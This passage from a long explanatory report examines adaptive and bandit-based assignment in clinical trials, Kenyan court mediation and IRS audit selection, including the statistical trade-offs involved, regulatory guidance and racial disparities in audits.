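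Pembrolizumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack tumours, has the strongest record among the graduates. In KEYNOTE-522, a trial of women with high-risk triple-negative cancer, 81.3% of those who got the drug were free of events after five years, compared with 72.3% of those who got a placebo (AJMC, 2023). The final analysis found that it also helped women live longer (CancerNetwork, *Pembrolizumab Demonstrates Durable EFS and OS Benefit in High-Risk TNBC*, 2026). But women in the trial kept taking the drug after surgery, so some of the benefit may have come from doses given too late to affect a measurement at surgery.

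Berry (2025), who designed I-SPY 2, reports in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* that nine of the 23 treatments tested graduated, and that regulators have since approved four of those nine for early breast cancer. Approval doesn't always confirm what the surrogate predicted. Neratinib, for example, graduated as a treatment before surgery, but its approval rests on a different trial, in which women took it for a year after surgery and other treatment.

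Complete response is also a better surrogate for survival in some cancers than in others. Rugo and colleagues note that it predicts survival especially well in triple-negative and HER2-positive cancers, but I-SPY 2 counted it equally in all eight subtypes. JNCCN 360 (2023) reported that pembrolizumab has since raised the complete response rate from 15.6% to 24.3% in a trial of 1,278 patients with oestrogen-receptor-positive, HER2-negative cancer. That increase is weaker evidence of longer survival than the same increase would be in triple-negative or HER2-positive cancer.

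## Who should benefit from an adaptive trial, its participants or those who come later?

The Jordan trial and I-SPY 2 both used response-adaptive randomisation, which changes people's odds of getting each treatment as results come in. Shifting the odds towards whatever seems to work should help the people in the trial. But the agency running it may also be choosing a treatment for thousands of others, and may owe the public a reliable estimate of what each treatment does. Each of these three objectives calls for a different way of assigning treatments. *Reinforcement Learning in Economics and Finance* (2020) notes that standard experiments serve the third, estimating what each treatment does.

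### Assigning the next 300 people

Suppose a city wants to know which of three letters persuades the most people to claim a benefit. It has sent each letter to 100 people, and 30 replied to letter A, 26 to B and 22 to C. If the city began with no opinion about which letter was best, A now has about a 70% chance of being the best, B about 25% and C about 5%. The city has another 300 people to write to.

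| Objective | Letter A | Letter B | Letter C | Expected replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most replies from these 300 people | 300 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Many replies over a longer trial (Thompson sampling) | 210 | 75 | 15 | 86 |
| Best choice of letter afterwards | 142 | 126 | 32 | 82 |
| Most precise comparison of all three letters | 100 | 100 | 100 | 78 |

If the aim is to choose a letter for later use, the city should send mostly A and B, in similar numbers. More data on C would help little because C is unlikely to win. More data on A alone wouldn't help much either, since the city's main doubt is whether B is better.

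The figures in that row come from exploration sampling, a rule that the economists Maximilian Kasy and Anja Sautmann published in 2021. If p is the probability that an option is the best, its share of the next wave is

q = p(1 − p) / Σ p(1 − p)

where the sum runs over all the options. For A, B and C, p(1 − p) is 0.21, 0.1875 and 0.0475, which gives shares of 47%, 42% and 11%. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the leading option never gets more than half of a wave. With only two options, the formula always splits people evenly, however far ahead one of them is.

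Exploration sampling is meant to keep policy regret small, which *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification* (2021) defines as the average outcome of the best option minus that of the option chosen. Whether that is worth a sacrifice by participants depends on how many people come later. In the trial, exploration sampling yields about eight fewer replies than sending everyone letter A. That sacrifice has no benefit if the city never uses the letters again, but if it then writes to 100,000 people, picking a letter one percentage point worse than the best one loses 1,000 replies.

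Kasy and Sautmann tested the rule in the field with an organisation that advises Indian farmers by phone. They compared six ways of recruiting farmers with an automated call, varying the time of day and whether a text message announced the call. The test showed that an organisation could use the rule in practice. It had no comparison group of farmers split evenly among the six options, so the evidence that the rule beats an even split comes from simulations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that the published theorem, that expected policy regret shrinks at the best possible exponential rate, is false.

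*Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving* (2022) warns that an adaptive experiment may drop options too quickly to show which one suits each kind of person. The Jordan trial's equal lottery reduced this risk.

### One infant on standard care

When a trial compares two treatments, participants benefit most if the odds of assignment shift towards the treatment that is doing better, but keeping the odds even is best for later patients. The most disputed example is a University of Michigan trial on newborns whose lungs were failing, reported in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985). The trial tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it while the lungs rest. In earlier studies at three centres, 28 of 40 dying infants over 2 kg had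 survived after ECMO, but those studies had no comparison group.

The doctors wanted a randomised trial but were "reluctant to withhold a lifesaving treatment from alternate patients", so they used a rule called randomised play-the-winner. The rule works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care. For each infant, someone draws a ball, gives the matching treatment and puts the ball back. If the infant survives, they add a ball for the same treatment, and if the infant dies, they add a ball for the other treatment.

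The first infant got ECMO and survived, leaving two ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The second got conventional care and died, which made the odds three to one in favor of ECMO. Every later draw came up ECMO. The rule stopped the draws after adding ten balls of one type, and two more infants then got ECMO without a draw. All 11 infants on ECMO survived.

Such a lopsided split was quite likely under this rule. If ECMO always saved the infant and conventional care never did, an average of two infants in ten would receive conventional care, and in more than a third of trials only one or none would. Bartlett and colleagues wrote afterwards that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. On the same assumptions, that would have raised the average only to 2.7 infants with two pairs or 3.1 with three.

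They also wrote that the study "proves that ECMO improves survival". *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) reports that critics, Ware among them, didn't accept this. The only infant given conventional care had been the sickest in the trial, and another hospital had just reported that all 15 of its infants with the same condition survived on a modified form of conventional ventilation. The doctors also handled consent unusually, asking parents only after the draw, and only if it had assigned their infant to ECMO. They wanted to spare parents an agonising choice over a treatment their child might not get.

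The reward in this trial was survival. Doctors knew within days whether an infant had survived, so the rule could use each result before the next infant arrived. One of the 11 survivors had a brain haemorrhage that caused severe neurological damage, but the rule counted only survival, so it added an ECMO ball for that infant as it did for the others.

Ware and colleagues at two Harvard hospitals decided they needed another trial. They assigned infants evenly to conventional care or ECMO until four had died on one treatment, then gave all later infants the other. In the first phase, six of the ten infants on conventional care survived, as did all nine on ECMO. The next 20 infants all got ECMO, and 19 survived. The difference was statistically significant, with an estimated gain in survival of at least 13 percentage points.

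In two years of records from the same hospitals, 11 of 13 such infants (85%) had died on conventional care. In the trial, 40% of those on conventional care died. The numbers are small, but the difference shows why sceptics wanted a comparison group treated at the same time.

*Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infant* (2002), a review of four trials, found that ECMO cut the risk of death by 56% (95% confidence interval 39% to 69%). The Michigan rule had favoured the better treatment, and it served its 12 patients well. But it produced too little evidence to convince other doctors, and four infants in the Harvard trial died on conventional care before doctors there knew which treatment was better.

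The dispute also discouraged doctors from using the method, and *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* says that they rarely used it for the next 20 years. One exception, a trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, used the same urn rule but added a starting period to prevent large imbalances.

### The case against shifting the odds

An uneven split between treatments reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference. If a trial puts 160 patients on one treatment and 40 on the other, its margin of error is 25% wider than with 100 on each. It would need about 313 patients, split in the same proportion, to be as precise as the even trial.

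Only 63 of those 313 patients would get the worse treatment, compared with 100 in the even trial, so participants are still better off. The longer trial disadvantages people outside it, who usually get the old treatment until the results are reported, which now happens 113 patients later.

*The Bayesian Design of Adaptive Clinical Trials* describes a long debate over whether this trade is worthwhile. The statisticians Korn and Freidlin argued that adaptive randomisation offers little advantage over a fixed ratio unless the new treatment is much better than the old one. Berry, the designer of I-SPY 2, disagreed. The case for adaptive randomisation is stronger when a trial tests several new treatments at once, because it can keep a fixed share of patients on standard care (about a fifth in I-SPY 2) and shift only the others towards the more promising new treatments. Each comparison with standard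 care then still has a reasonable number of patients on both sides.

Shifting the odds of assignment to each treatment can also make a treatment appear to have an effect when it has none, if patients or their care change during the trial. In *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats this as perhaps the most worrying problem.

Suppose a new drug does nothing, but general care improves during the trial, so that 40% of the first 100 patients recover and 60% of the next 100. The first 100 are split evenly between the drug and standard care, the drug gets ahead by luck, and the trial then gives it to 80 of the next 100. Overall, we would expect 68 of 130 patients on the drug to recover (52%), compared with 32 of 70 on standard care (46%). The gap of nearly seven points arises only because a larger share of the drug's patients joined in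 the second half, when care was better.

The remedy is to compare patients with others who enrolled at about the same time. Within each half of this example, the expected recovery rates are identical. The comparison works only if enough patients get each treatment in every period, which is another reason to fix the control share. The later infants in Ware's trial had no such comparison group, so some colleagues told Ware that the even assignment should have continued.

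Luck also biases the results, because an option that starts badly by chance gets few later patients and its average stays too low. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes corrections that reweight the results, but they work only if someone recorded each person's exact odds of being assigned to each option.

Adaptive randomisation shifts the odds towards the treatment that is doing better, but at odds of four to one, one patient in five still gets the treatment that the results suggest is worse. An even split gives it to half the patients, but the trial can stop as soon as the evidence is strong, and then nobody has to get the worse treatment. Shifting the odds is most defensible when patients are in immediate danger and few others will need treatment later. For a common disease, a quick and convincing answer probably saves more people.

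### REMAP-CAP in the pandemic

REMAP-CAP, a trial of treatments for severe pneumonia, tried to benefit both its participants and later patients. Researchers conceived it after the 2009 influenza pandemic, and Berry dates the start of its design to 2014, so it was ready when COVID-19 arrived. It is a platform trial, which keeps running while treatments enter and leave. Each group of competing treatments forms a "domain", and a patient can join several domains. *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care* reports that the trial has enrolled more than 13,000 patients in over 300 hospitals since 2016, with nearly half of the patients in more than one domain.

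The trial adjusted the odds of assignment to each treatment in the interest of its participants. According to *Operationalisation of the Randomized Embedded Multifactorial Adaptive Platform for COVID-19 trials*, using the results early means that patients "may benefit from the accruing data".

The trial's best-known decision concerned tocilizumab and sarilumab, arthritis drugs that block an inflammatory signal called interleukin-6. In early 2021 its investigators reported that 28% of critically ill patients given tocilizumab died in hospital, compared with 22% of those given sarilumab and 36% of those given neither. The investigators declared a treatment superior once the probability that it was better passed 99%, and both drugs met that threshold.

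Adaptive odds can't have contributed much to the main comparison, because the groups were close to equal, with 353 patients on tocilizumab and 402 on standard care. Frequent analysis and a clear threshold for stopping contributed more. The evidence on sarilumab came from only 48 patients at that point. *Tocilizumab, sarilumab and anakinra in critically ill patients with COVID-19*, a later report on the same domain, covers 133 hospitals in nine countries and found the two drugs equally effective and a third, anakinra, ineffective.

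Care for COVID-19 changed quickly during 2020 as steroids became standard, so REMAP-CAP faced the drift that worries regulators. Its statistical model adjusted separately for each two-week period.

### What regulators ask for

E20 is a draft from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings drug regulators and companies together to agree on common rules. ICH members endorsed it for consultation in June 2025, and the FDA published it that September as non-binding guidance. It covers trials meant to confirm that a treatment works.

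A company that wants to change the odds of assignment during a trial must specify the procedure in advance, justify it, and explain how it will handle changes over time. E20 suggests changing the odds only once or a few times, and combining the results from each stage of the trial using weights fixed beforehand. It also mentions re-randomisation tests as a remedy, which check a result against the assignments that the same rule could have produced. But it warns that a trial using these tests may have less power than one with fixed odds. The company should not see or control the changing odds, because anyone who knows them can guess which treatment is ahead.

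The draft discourages rules without any randomness, such as giving the next patient the same treatment after a success and the other treatment after a failure. Under such a rule, staff could predict the next assignment and choose whom to enrol accordingly. The Michigan urn avoided this because assignments were drawn from it at random.

E20 also points out that if the reward, and so the odds of assignment, depend only on effectiveness, few patients may get a treatment that is slightly less effective but much safer, and the trial may end without enough data to judge it.

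In January 2026 the FDA added a second draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). It notes that Bayesian calculations can govern when and how a trial adapts, but it deals mainly with using them to show that a drug works. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026), companies must supply an explicit criterion for success, reasons for their starting assumptions, evidence of the design's error rates (often from simulations), and computations that a regulator can check.

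Drug companies and European industry groups objected that E20 requires more justification for adaptive designs than for ordinary ones, as Eglovitch (2026) reported in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*. E20 was not among the guidelines the ICH finalised in June 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026).

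These drafts apply to medicines, so a charity or court that changes the odds of assigning people to each service doesn't have to follow them. Drift and lost statistical power still affect its results in the same way.

### Trying out mediators in Kenya

Kenya's courts send some civil cases to a mediator before trial. The parties have 70 days to reach an agreement, and if they fail, the case goes back to a judge, often for years. Court officers have traditionally chosen the mediators themselves, with barely better results than assigning them in turn. *SMaRT* (Farabi, Marti Pinto et al., 2026) describes an algorithm that would recommend a mediator for each case, subject to the officer's approval.

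Mediators differ a great deal in skill. One who is a standard deviation better than average raises the chance of agreement by about 13 percentage points, after allowing for the kind of case and the court. None of the recorded personal characteristics predicts who will be good, so the court can find out only by giving new mediators cases.

The algorithm maximises

Σ xᵤᵥ·(μᵤ + pᵥ) − λ·Σ ξᵤ²

where xᵤᵥ is the share of case v assigned to mediator u, pᵥ is the chance that an average mediator would settle the case, and μᵤ is what this mediator adds to that chance. The court prefers mediators to have no more than three cases at once, and ξᵤ is the number above the limit. The weight λ turns overwork into lost agreements. If λ is 0.05, a mediator's first extra case costs as much as five percentage points of one case's chance of agreement, and the second costs another 15. The calculation also includes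 likely future cases, so it may hold back a good mediator whom another court will soon need more.

Farabi and colleagues tested SMaRT in simulations built from 30,633 past cases and about 2,100 mediators. In the table, SMaRT uses a λ of 0.01. Except in the first and last rows, the algorithm starts with the information that six years of records would provide about each mediator. Overload is the number of days a year that an average mediator spends one case over the limit.

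| Rule | Cases ending in agreement | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator with the fewest cases | 46.7% | 0.1 |
| Best estimate so far, within the limit | 47.3% | 0.4 |
| Thompson sampling, within the limit | 48.9% | 0.3 |
| SMaRT without deliberate exploration | 44.8% | 37.2 |
| SMaRT with Thompson sampling | 49.5% | 9.3 |
| SMaRT if it knew every mediator's quality | 61.7% | 52.7 |

Without exploration, SMaRT does worse than ignoring quality, because it keeps overloading experienced mediators with good records and never identifies better newcomers. Exploration adds nearly five percentage points. The more elaborate planning adds little, since ordinary Thompson sampling comes within 0.6 points with far less overload. Deliberate exploration matters less when the algorithm starts with no information about any mediator, because the caseload limit then spreads the work widely enough to test people.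 In that setting, SMaRT does better without Thompson sampling, by 51.8% to 49.9%.

These averages include the cases used for learning, but they don't show which litigants are worse off as a result. Suppose a proven mediator raises the chance of agreement by ten percentage points and a newcomer is expected not to change it. The people whose case goes to the newcomer lose those ten points, and they face a trial if mediation fails. What the court learns helps later litigants, but most of the people assigned to newcomers may never use the court's mediators again. Some cases must still go to newcomers, or the court will run short of proven mediators as the old ones leave.

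The reward also doesn't measure the quality of an agreement. A mediator who pressed the weaker party into a bad settlement would score as well as one who negotiated a fair settlement, and would get more cases as a result.

SMaRT had not been deployed when Farabi and colleagues described it in 2026. The courts were piloting a feature that suggests mediators, and SMaRT was expected to run it. The project had approval for a year-long randomised trial. If the algorithm significantly raised agreement rates and reduced overload, the comparison group would also move to SMaRT after the trial.

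## What should an algorithm that selects tax audits maximise?

A clinical trial needs a reliable estimate once, when it ends. A tax agency needs new estimates all the time while it collects money, and any audit it chooses for measurement is one it can't use to pursue a likely debt. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has to recover unpaid tax and also estimate the tax gap, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay. The gap grew from about $496 billion a year in 2014 to a projected $688 billion in 2021, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence May Help IRS Close the Tax Gap* (2024). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, investigates federal agencies for Congress.)

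### Two kinds of audit

The IRS has traditionally kept research audits separate from operational audits, which aim to recover money. Research audits cover a random sample of taxpayers, and examiners check each return almost line by line. Operational audits usually cover only a few items. For tax year 2014, research audits made up about 2% of all audits.

The IRS uses research audits to estimate the tax gap and to build a formula, the Discriminant Function, which scores returns by how likely an audit is to change the tax owed. High-scoring returns are more likely to get an operational audit. The IRS's *National Research Program Overview* (2023), part of its staff manual, says that research audits that find nothing wrong are "just as important" as those with large adjustments, because building the formula requires comparing accurate returns with inaccurate ones.

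Operational audits, by contrast, have not been used to update the formula or the estimate. Stanford HAI's *How an Active Learning System Can Help Close the U.S. Tax Gap* (2020) describes a Stanford University project to change this. Because the research sample was also shrinking, from 50,000 returns at its peak to a few thousand, the researchers asked whether one set of audits could both collect unpaid tax and measure the tax gap.

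### Why the likeliest offenders make a bad sample

Suppose a tax agency is responsible for 1,000 people and can audit 100 of them. It has identified 100 people as risky, and they underpay by an average of $5,000. The other 900 underpay by an average of $200, so the total unpaid is $680,000.

Auditing the risky group recovers $500,000 but gives the agency no data on anyone else. If the agency assumes everyone underpays as much as the people it audited, it will estimate total unpaid tax at $5 million. If it assumes the others pay in full, it will estimate $500,000, and it won't notice if they start to cheat more. Auditing 100 people at random gives the right estimate on average but recovers only about $68,000.

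A mixture does both jobs fairly well. If the agency picks 80 of the risky people and 20 of the others at random, it recovers about $404,000. Each audited person in the risky group then stands for 100/80, or 1.25, people, and each one in the other group stands for 900/20, or 45. The estimate is

80 × $5,000 × 1.25 + 20 × $200 × 45 = $680,000

on average. This is inverse propensity weighting, the method that Eva's designers used to compare ways of testing travellers. Its weakness is noise. If one of the 20 people owes $4,200 instead of $200, the estimate rises by $180,000.

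### A bandit that collects and estimates

Henderson and colleagues, a team from Stanford, the IRS and other institutions, call this an "optimize-and-estimate" problem. (Eva also had to catch and estimate, but it relied on a minimum number of tests per group.) Each year, the algorithm chooses a batch of K returns from a new pool. It may never meet the same taxpayer twice, so it has to learn which features of a return predict underpayment. The reward is the change in tax owed that the examiner records. The algorithm should minimise

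E [ Σ (best possible reward − reward obtained) ] + Var(μ − μ̂)

where μ is the average underpayment in the whole pool and μ̂ is the estimate of it. The first term is regret and the second measures how much the estimate's error varies. The designers also require the estimate to be unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions.

The formula adds dollars to squared dollars without a weight to relate them, so whoever tunes the algorithm has to decide how much revenue a better estimate is worth.

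The team's method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, starts with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest uses 500 items from each return to predict the adjustment, r̂. The algorithm then converts each prediction into a score:

ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(r̂ − κ)))

Here κ is the K-th highest prediction, which would be the cut-off if the agency audited the K riskiest returns. A return at the cut-off scores 0.5. If predictions are in thousands of dollars, a return $2,000 below the cut-off scores 0.45 when α is 0.1, but 0.12 when α is 1. A low α therefore makes the selection almost random, and a high α concentrates it on the riskiest returns.

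Next, the algorithm groups returns with similar scores into bins. For each audit, it picks a bin with probability proportional to the bin's average score, then picks a return from that bin at random. Suppose three bins hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 returns and have average scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Of 600 audits, about 60 go to the first bin, 180 to the second and 360 to the third. A return's chance of an audit is then 1%, 6% or 36%, depending on its bin.

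When the results arrive, the algorithm estimates the average by inverse propensity weighting and retrains the forest. The agency can also set a minimum probability for every bin, which prevents a few low-risk returns from getting very large weights.

### Results on old audits

Henderson and colleagues tested the method only on past audits. They used research audits from 2006 to 2014, so they knew the result for any return an algorithm might pick.

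In each simulated year, every algorithm chose 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000 and got the results a year late. Choices in the first two years were random. The team ran the test 20 times, each time with a different 80% of the data. In the table, bias is the average error of the estimate and spread is its standard deviation across the runs, both as percentages of the true figure. "No change" means an adjustment of less than $200.

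| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, higher revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, better estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits, estimate from the random ones | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
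| The same audits, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Highest predictions only, estimate from the model | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |

Every targeted method found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random selection, and the differences between the targeted methods could be due to chance. Auditing the returns with the highest predicted unpaid tax worked well without deliberate exploration, probably because the predictions were noisy enough to produce a varied set of audits. But this method's estimate of average unpaid tax was off by 16%.

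The case for Adaptive Bin Sampling is less clear when estimates are judged on spread as well as bias. By that combined measure, its better estimate had a typical error of about 25%, compared with about 10% for the model-based estimate that used some random audits. The model-based estimate was biased but usually closer to the truth on this test.

Two arguments still favour the unbiased method. Noise shrinks as the number of audits grows, so it might fall from 25% with 600 audits to about 5% with 15,000, while bias need not shrink. The IRS also couldn't measure the bias as the researchers did, because it never knows the true average. Federal guidance from 2018 required "statistically valid" estimates of improper payments. Later guidance gave agencies more discretion, but unbiased estimates remained an IRS priority.

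Exploration also affected who got audited. The team tried an optimistic method that, like Eva's index, favours cases with uncertain predictions. It selected more high earners than the method that chose only the cases with the highest predictions, but found no more unpaid tax. Underpayments vary widely among high earners, and part of that variation would remain however many of them the IRS audited.

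Alan Plumley, an IRS researcher, raised a different objection at a 2022 webinar, according to Shaw's *Machine Learning May Improve Audit Efficiency, Study Finds*. He said the agency needs unbiased estimates for individual lines of the tax return more than it needs one for the total. An algorithm that estimates the overall average well can still leave too few audits to show which deduction people get wrong.

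The reward also counts only the underpayment that examiners find. When the IRS corrects for what they miss, its estimate of underreporting by individuals rises from $145 billion to $278 billion, according to GAO. An algorithm trained on recorded adjustments learns where examiners detect errors. Henderson and colleagues note that even research audits may miss a lot of underreporting by the highest earners.

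### How the IRS changed its research audits

Henderson and colleagues wrote that the IRS was incorporating their results and related research into its selection methods. GAO's 2024 review, *Tax Gap*, reports that for tax year 2019 the IRS selected 4,000 returns for research audits in the traditional way and 4,000 with the help of machine learning. The IRS then dropped the traditional method.

The new method uses risk predictions to draw two samples of tax returns. The first, of 1,500 returns, gives every taxpayer some chance of selection and groups returns by how much they might reveal about new kinds of error. The second, of 2,500, targets returns with a high chance of a large adjustment. The split resembles one between exploration and exploitation, but the method is simpler than Adaptive Bin Sampling, which draws one sample for both purposes. For tax year 2020, the IRS cut its research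 audits because of the pandemic backlog and kept only the first sample.

Officials told GAO that the smaller samples would make the overall estimate less certain. The new sample included fewer than 500 returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers, down from more than 2,500 a year in the traditional sample.

GAO also found that draft documents described several possible designs, but the IRS had not recorded which trade-offs it chose. The IRS had no plan for evaluating the new method and no targets for its performance. Officials said the method was still a pilot, although the IRS had already decided to use it for future samples.

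### Estimating a racial gap without data on race

The operational audits raise a different question, because the choice of target helps to determine who gets audited. The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated it for about 148 million returns from tax year 2014. They used Bayes' rule to combine a taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood into a probability of being Black. They then calculated the gap in audit rates as

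Σ bᵢyᵢ / Σ bᵢ − Σ (1 − bᵢ)yᵢ / Σ (1 − bᵢ)

where bᵢ is the probability that taxpayer i is Black and yᵢ is 1 if the IRS audited that person and 0 if not. An audit of someone with a 70% probability counts as 0.7 of an audit of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of an audit of somebody else.

This formula tends to understate the gap. Suppose everyone in a town has a 50% probability of being Black, and the IRS audits 2% of the Black residents and none of the others. The formula splits each audit equally between the two groups, so the estimated audit rate is 1% for both.

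A second method fits a straight line to audit rates against the probability that a taxpayer is Black, then compares the rates the line predicts at probabilities of zero and one. This overstates the gap if names and neighbourhoods are associated with audits for reasons other than race, such as poverty. If the first method understates the gap and the second overstates it, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The researchers checked this with about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to voter records in North Carolina, where voters report their own race. Both errors ran in the expected directions for taxpayers overall and for those who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit.

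The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 times the rate of other taxpayers by the lower estimate (1.24% versus 0.43%) and 4.7 times by the higher one. Results were similar for four other years between 2010 and 2018.

Only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates arose because Black taxpayers claim the credit more often and the IRS audits claimants at more than four times the rate of other taxpayers. Around 70% arose because, among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. The gap remained when Elzayn and colleagues compared people who had underpaid by similar amounts.

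### Three targets and three taxpayers

The selection system did not use race, so the researchers examined what it was designed to find. An invented example shows how much the target matters. Ana claims a credit for a nephew who may not have lived with her long enough. Ben, a contractor, probably left out so much income that he appears to qualify for a credit. Carla probably made a small mistake in reporting her earnings.

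| Taxpayer | Chance of an error | Unpaid tax if there is one | Part that is wrongly claimed credit | Expected unpaid tax | Expected wrong credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | $3,000 | $3,000 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Ben | 50% | $12,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| Carla | 90% | $300 | $100 | $270 | $90 |

An algorithm that maximises the chance of finding an error selects Carla for audit. One that maximises the expected amount of unpaid tax found selects Ben, and one that targets wrongly claimed credits selects Ana.

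Elzayn and colleagues used research audits to simulate how an algorithm would select audits under different targets. When it targeted wrongly claimed credits, it audited Black claimants at a higher rate than other claimants, but when it targeted total unpaid tax, it audited them at a lower rate. The claimants who underpaid the most were typically people like Ben and were disproportionately not Black. Returns from Black taxpayers appeared more likely to break the complicated rules about which children a person can claim. An earlier version of the study, from January 2023, found that minimising the share of audits that resulted in no change also tended to raise the audit rate for Black taxpayers.

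The main IRS system for auditing people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit was designed to find wrongly claimed credits. This is partly because the Clinton administration and House Republicans agreed in 1997 to preserve funding for the credit in exchange for stricter enforcement. Federal law also requires agencies to report improper payments, and about a quarter of spending on the credit is improper.

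Credit claims are also cheaper to audit. The IRS can check Ana's claim by post, but it usually needs an examiner to find Ben's missing income. If the postal audit costs $150 and the examiner costs $1,500, the expected return on each dollar spent is $16 for auditing Ana and $4 for auditing Ben. Cheap postal audits therefore draw enforcement towards people with low incomes, even if nobody sets out to target them. In 2014, the IRS did 94% of its audits of people claiming the credit by post.

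Plumley argued that the IRS should select audits by the ratio of revenue to cost, which in this example would mean auditing Ana. Henderson replied that cost matters, but that putting it first could lead the agency to stop auditing parts of the income range where people underpay.

Elzayn and colleagues found that a different target would uncover more unpaid tax, but they held the number of audited claimants fixed, and the average audit became more expensive. With a fixed budget, the IRS would have to do fewer audits, so the gain might shrink or disappear.

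### Counting silence as success

GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) describes the Dependent Database, which selected most of these audits. It checked each return against fixed rules, for example by comparing the children claimed with custody and birth records. A second model, introduced in 2009, scored the flagged returns, and the IRS audited from the highest score down until it reached its planned workload. Staff reviewed the system once a year, but it was not a bandit, because it did not choose any returns in order to learn from them.

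Its scoring had obvious faults. Some risk scores differed by sex and had not changed since 2001. Under certain conditions, a return could get a lower score than another even though it broke all the same rules and more.

The system's main performance measure was the no-change rate, the share of audits that leave the tax bill unchanged. The IRS wants a low rate because that suggests it is auditing the right people. But when someone doesn't answer its letters, the IRS disallows the claim and records a change, which lowers the rate. Between 2017 and 2022, 25% to 36% of the system's audits ended without a reply.

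Suppose 100 audits find 60 errors and 10 correct returns, and 30 people don't reply. The official no-change rate is 10%. If half of those who didn't reply were entitled to the credit, the true rate would be 25%. The IRS also uses past results to plan future audits, so it may select more of the kinds of returns whose filers tend not to reply. Its research found that Black taxpayers were less likely than others to respond. Officials told GAO that earlier research had not suggested many non-responders were eligible, and that the resulting error was about the same for Black taxpayers and others.

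A separate planning tool sets the number of each type of audit. Staff can set it to maximise revenue or the response rate, or to minimise the no-change rate or the time an audit takes. Officials said different weights on these goals tend to produce similar plans. GAO took this to mean the IRS might be able to pursue racial equity without losing much revenue. That may be too optimistic, because the tool plans work only for a division that mostly audits refundable credits. It doesn't test whether the division's staff would recover more money by auditing other kinds of taxpayer.

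### What changed, and what is in use in 2026

The agency's researchers confirmed the racial gap in 2023 and named outdated models and incomplete data on children as possible causes. The IRS said it would do fewer postal audits of certain credits and pay more attention to high earners and large businesses. In 2024 it replaced the 2009 scoring model with a newer machine-learning model, which staff had judged in a pilot partly by the revenue it found. The new model selected largely different returns from the old one, and a smaller share of its audits ended with no change to the tax owed. But a high share ended by default, a category that includes people who don't reply, so part of the improvement may not be real.

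GAO made six recommendations, including that the IRS calculate the no-change rate with and without these default audits, and the IRS agreed to all six. By December 2025, it had carried out two of the 16 recommendations in this and two other GAO reports on audits and the tax gap. In May 2025, *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection*, a report by the agency's inspector general, TIGTA, called for a plan to check whether several other selection models were delivering the expected benefits. Elzayn and colleagues' data end with tax year 2018, so their study can't show whether the racial gap has narrowed since.

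GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the fullest official account of the AI the IRS uses now. In June 2025 the IRS had 126 AI projects. Of these, 43 dealt with tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those 43 were in operation. Most of the compliance tools give a risk score or recommend an audit, and an official decides what to do. A bandit doesn't work that way, but 65 of the 126 projects were exempt from public reporting, so outsiders can't rule out that one of them is a bandit.

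Staff cuts have since put much of this work in doubt. The agency's research group lost 63 people who worked on AI, and the team that oversees AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff. The IRS as a whole lost about 40% of its IT workers in 2025, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). Money (2026) reports that nearly a third of audit staff have gone. One official told GAO that the agency might not deploy a model for prioritising audits because it might have nobody to carry out the audits. Officials also warned that fewer audits would leave less data for training models, especially when tax law changes.

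The IRS still plans to use more AI. It agreed to all eight recommendations in the 2026 report, which include identifying the skills it needs and measuring what each project achieves. All eight were open when GAO published their status, and GAO expected the agency's first formal update in fall 2026.

### Costs that revenue leaves out

A reward for recovered tax leaves out the burden audits place on people who owe nothing. In Henderson and colleagues' test, even the best methods found no meaningful error in more than a third of their audits. The IRS conducts about two-thirds of its audits of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit before paying the refund, and it typically holds the money until the audit ends. The average credit in 2014 was $2,122, a large sum for a low-income family to wait for. Elzayn and colleagues cite evidence that audits can discourage people from claiming benefits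 they are entitled to. An algorithm could subtract a penalty for each audit that finds nothing, but this would steer audits towards returns like Carla's, where an error is likely but small. It would also steer them towards people who don't reply, unless the agency stopped counting their silence as a change.

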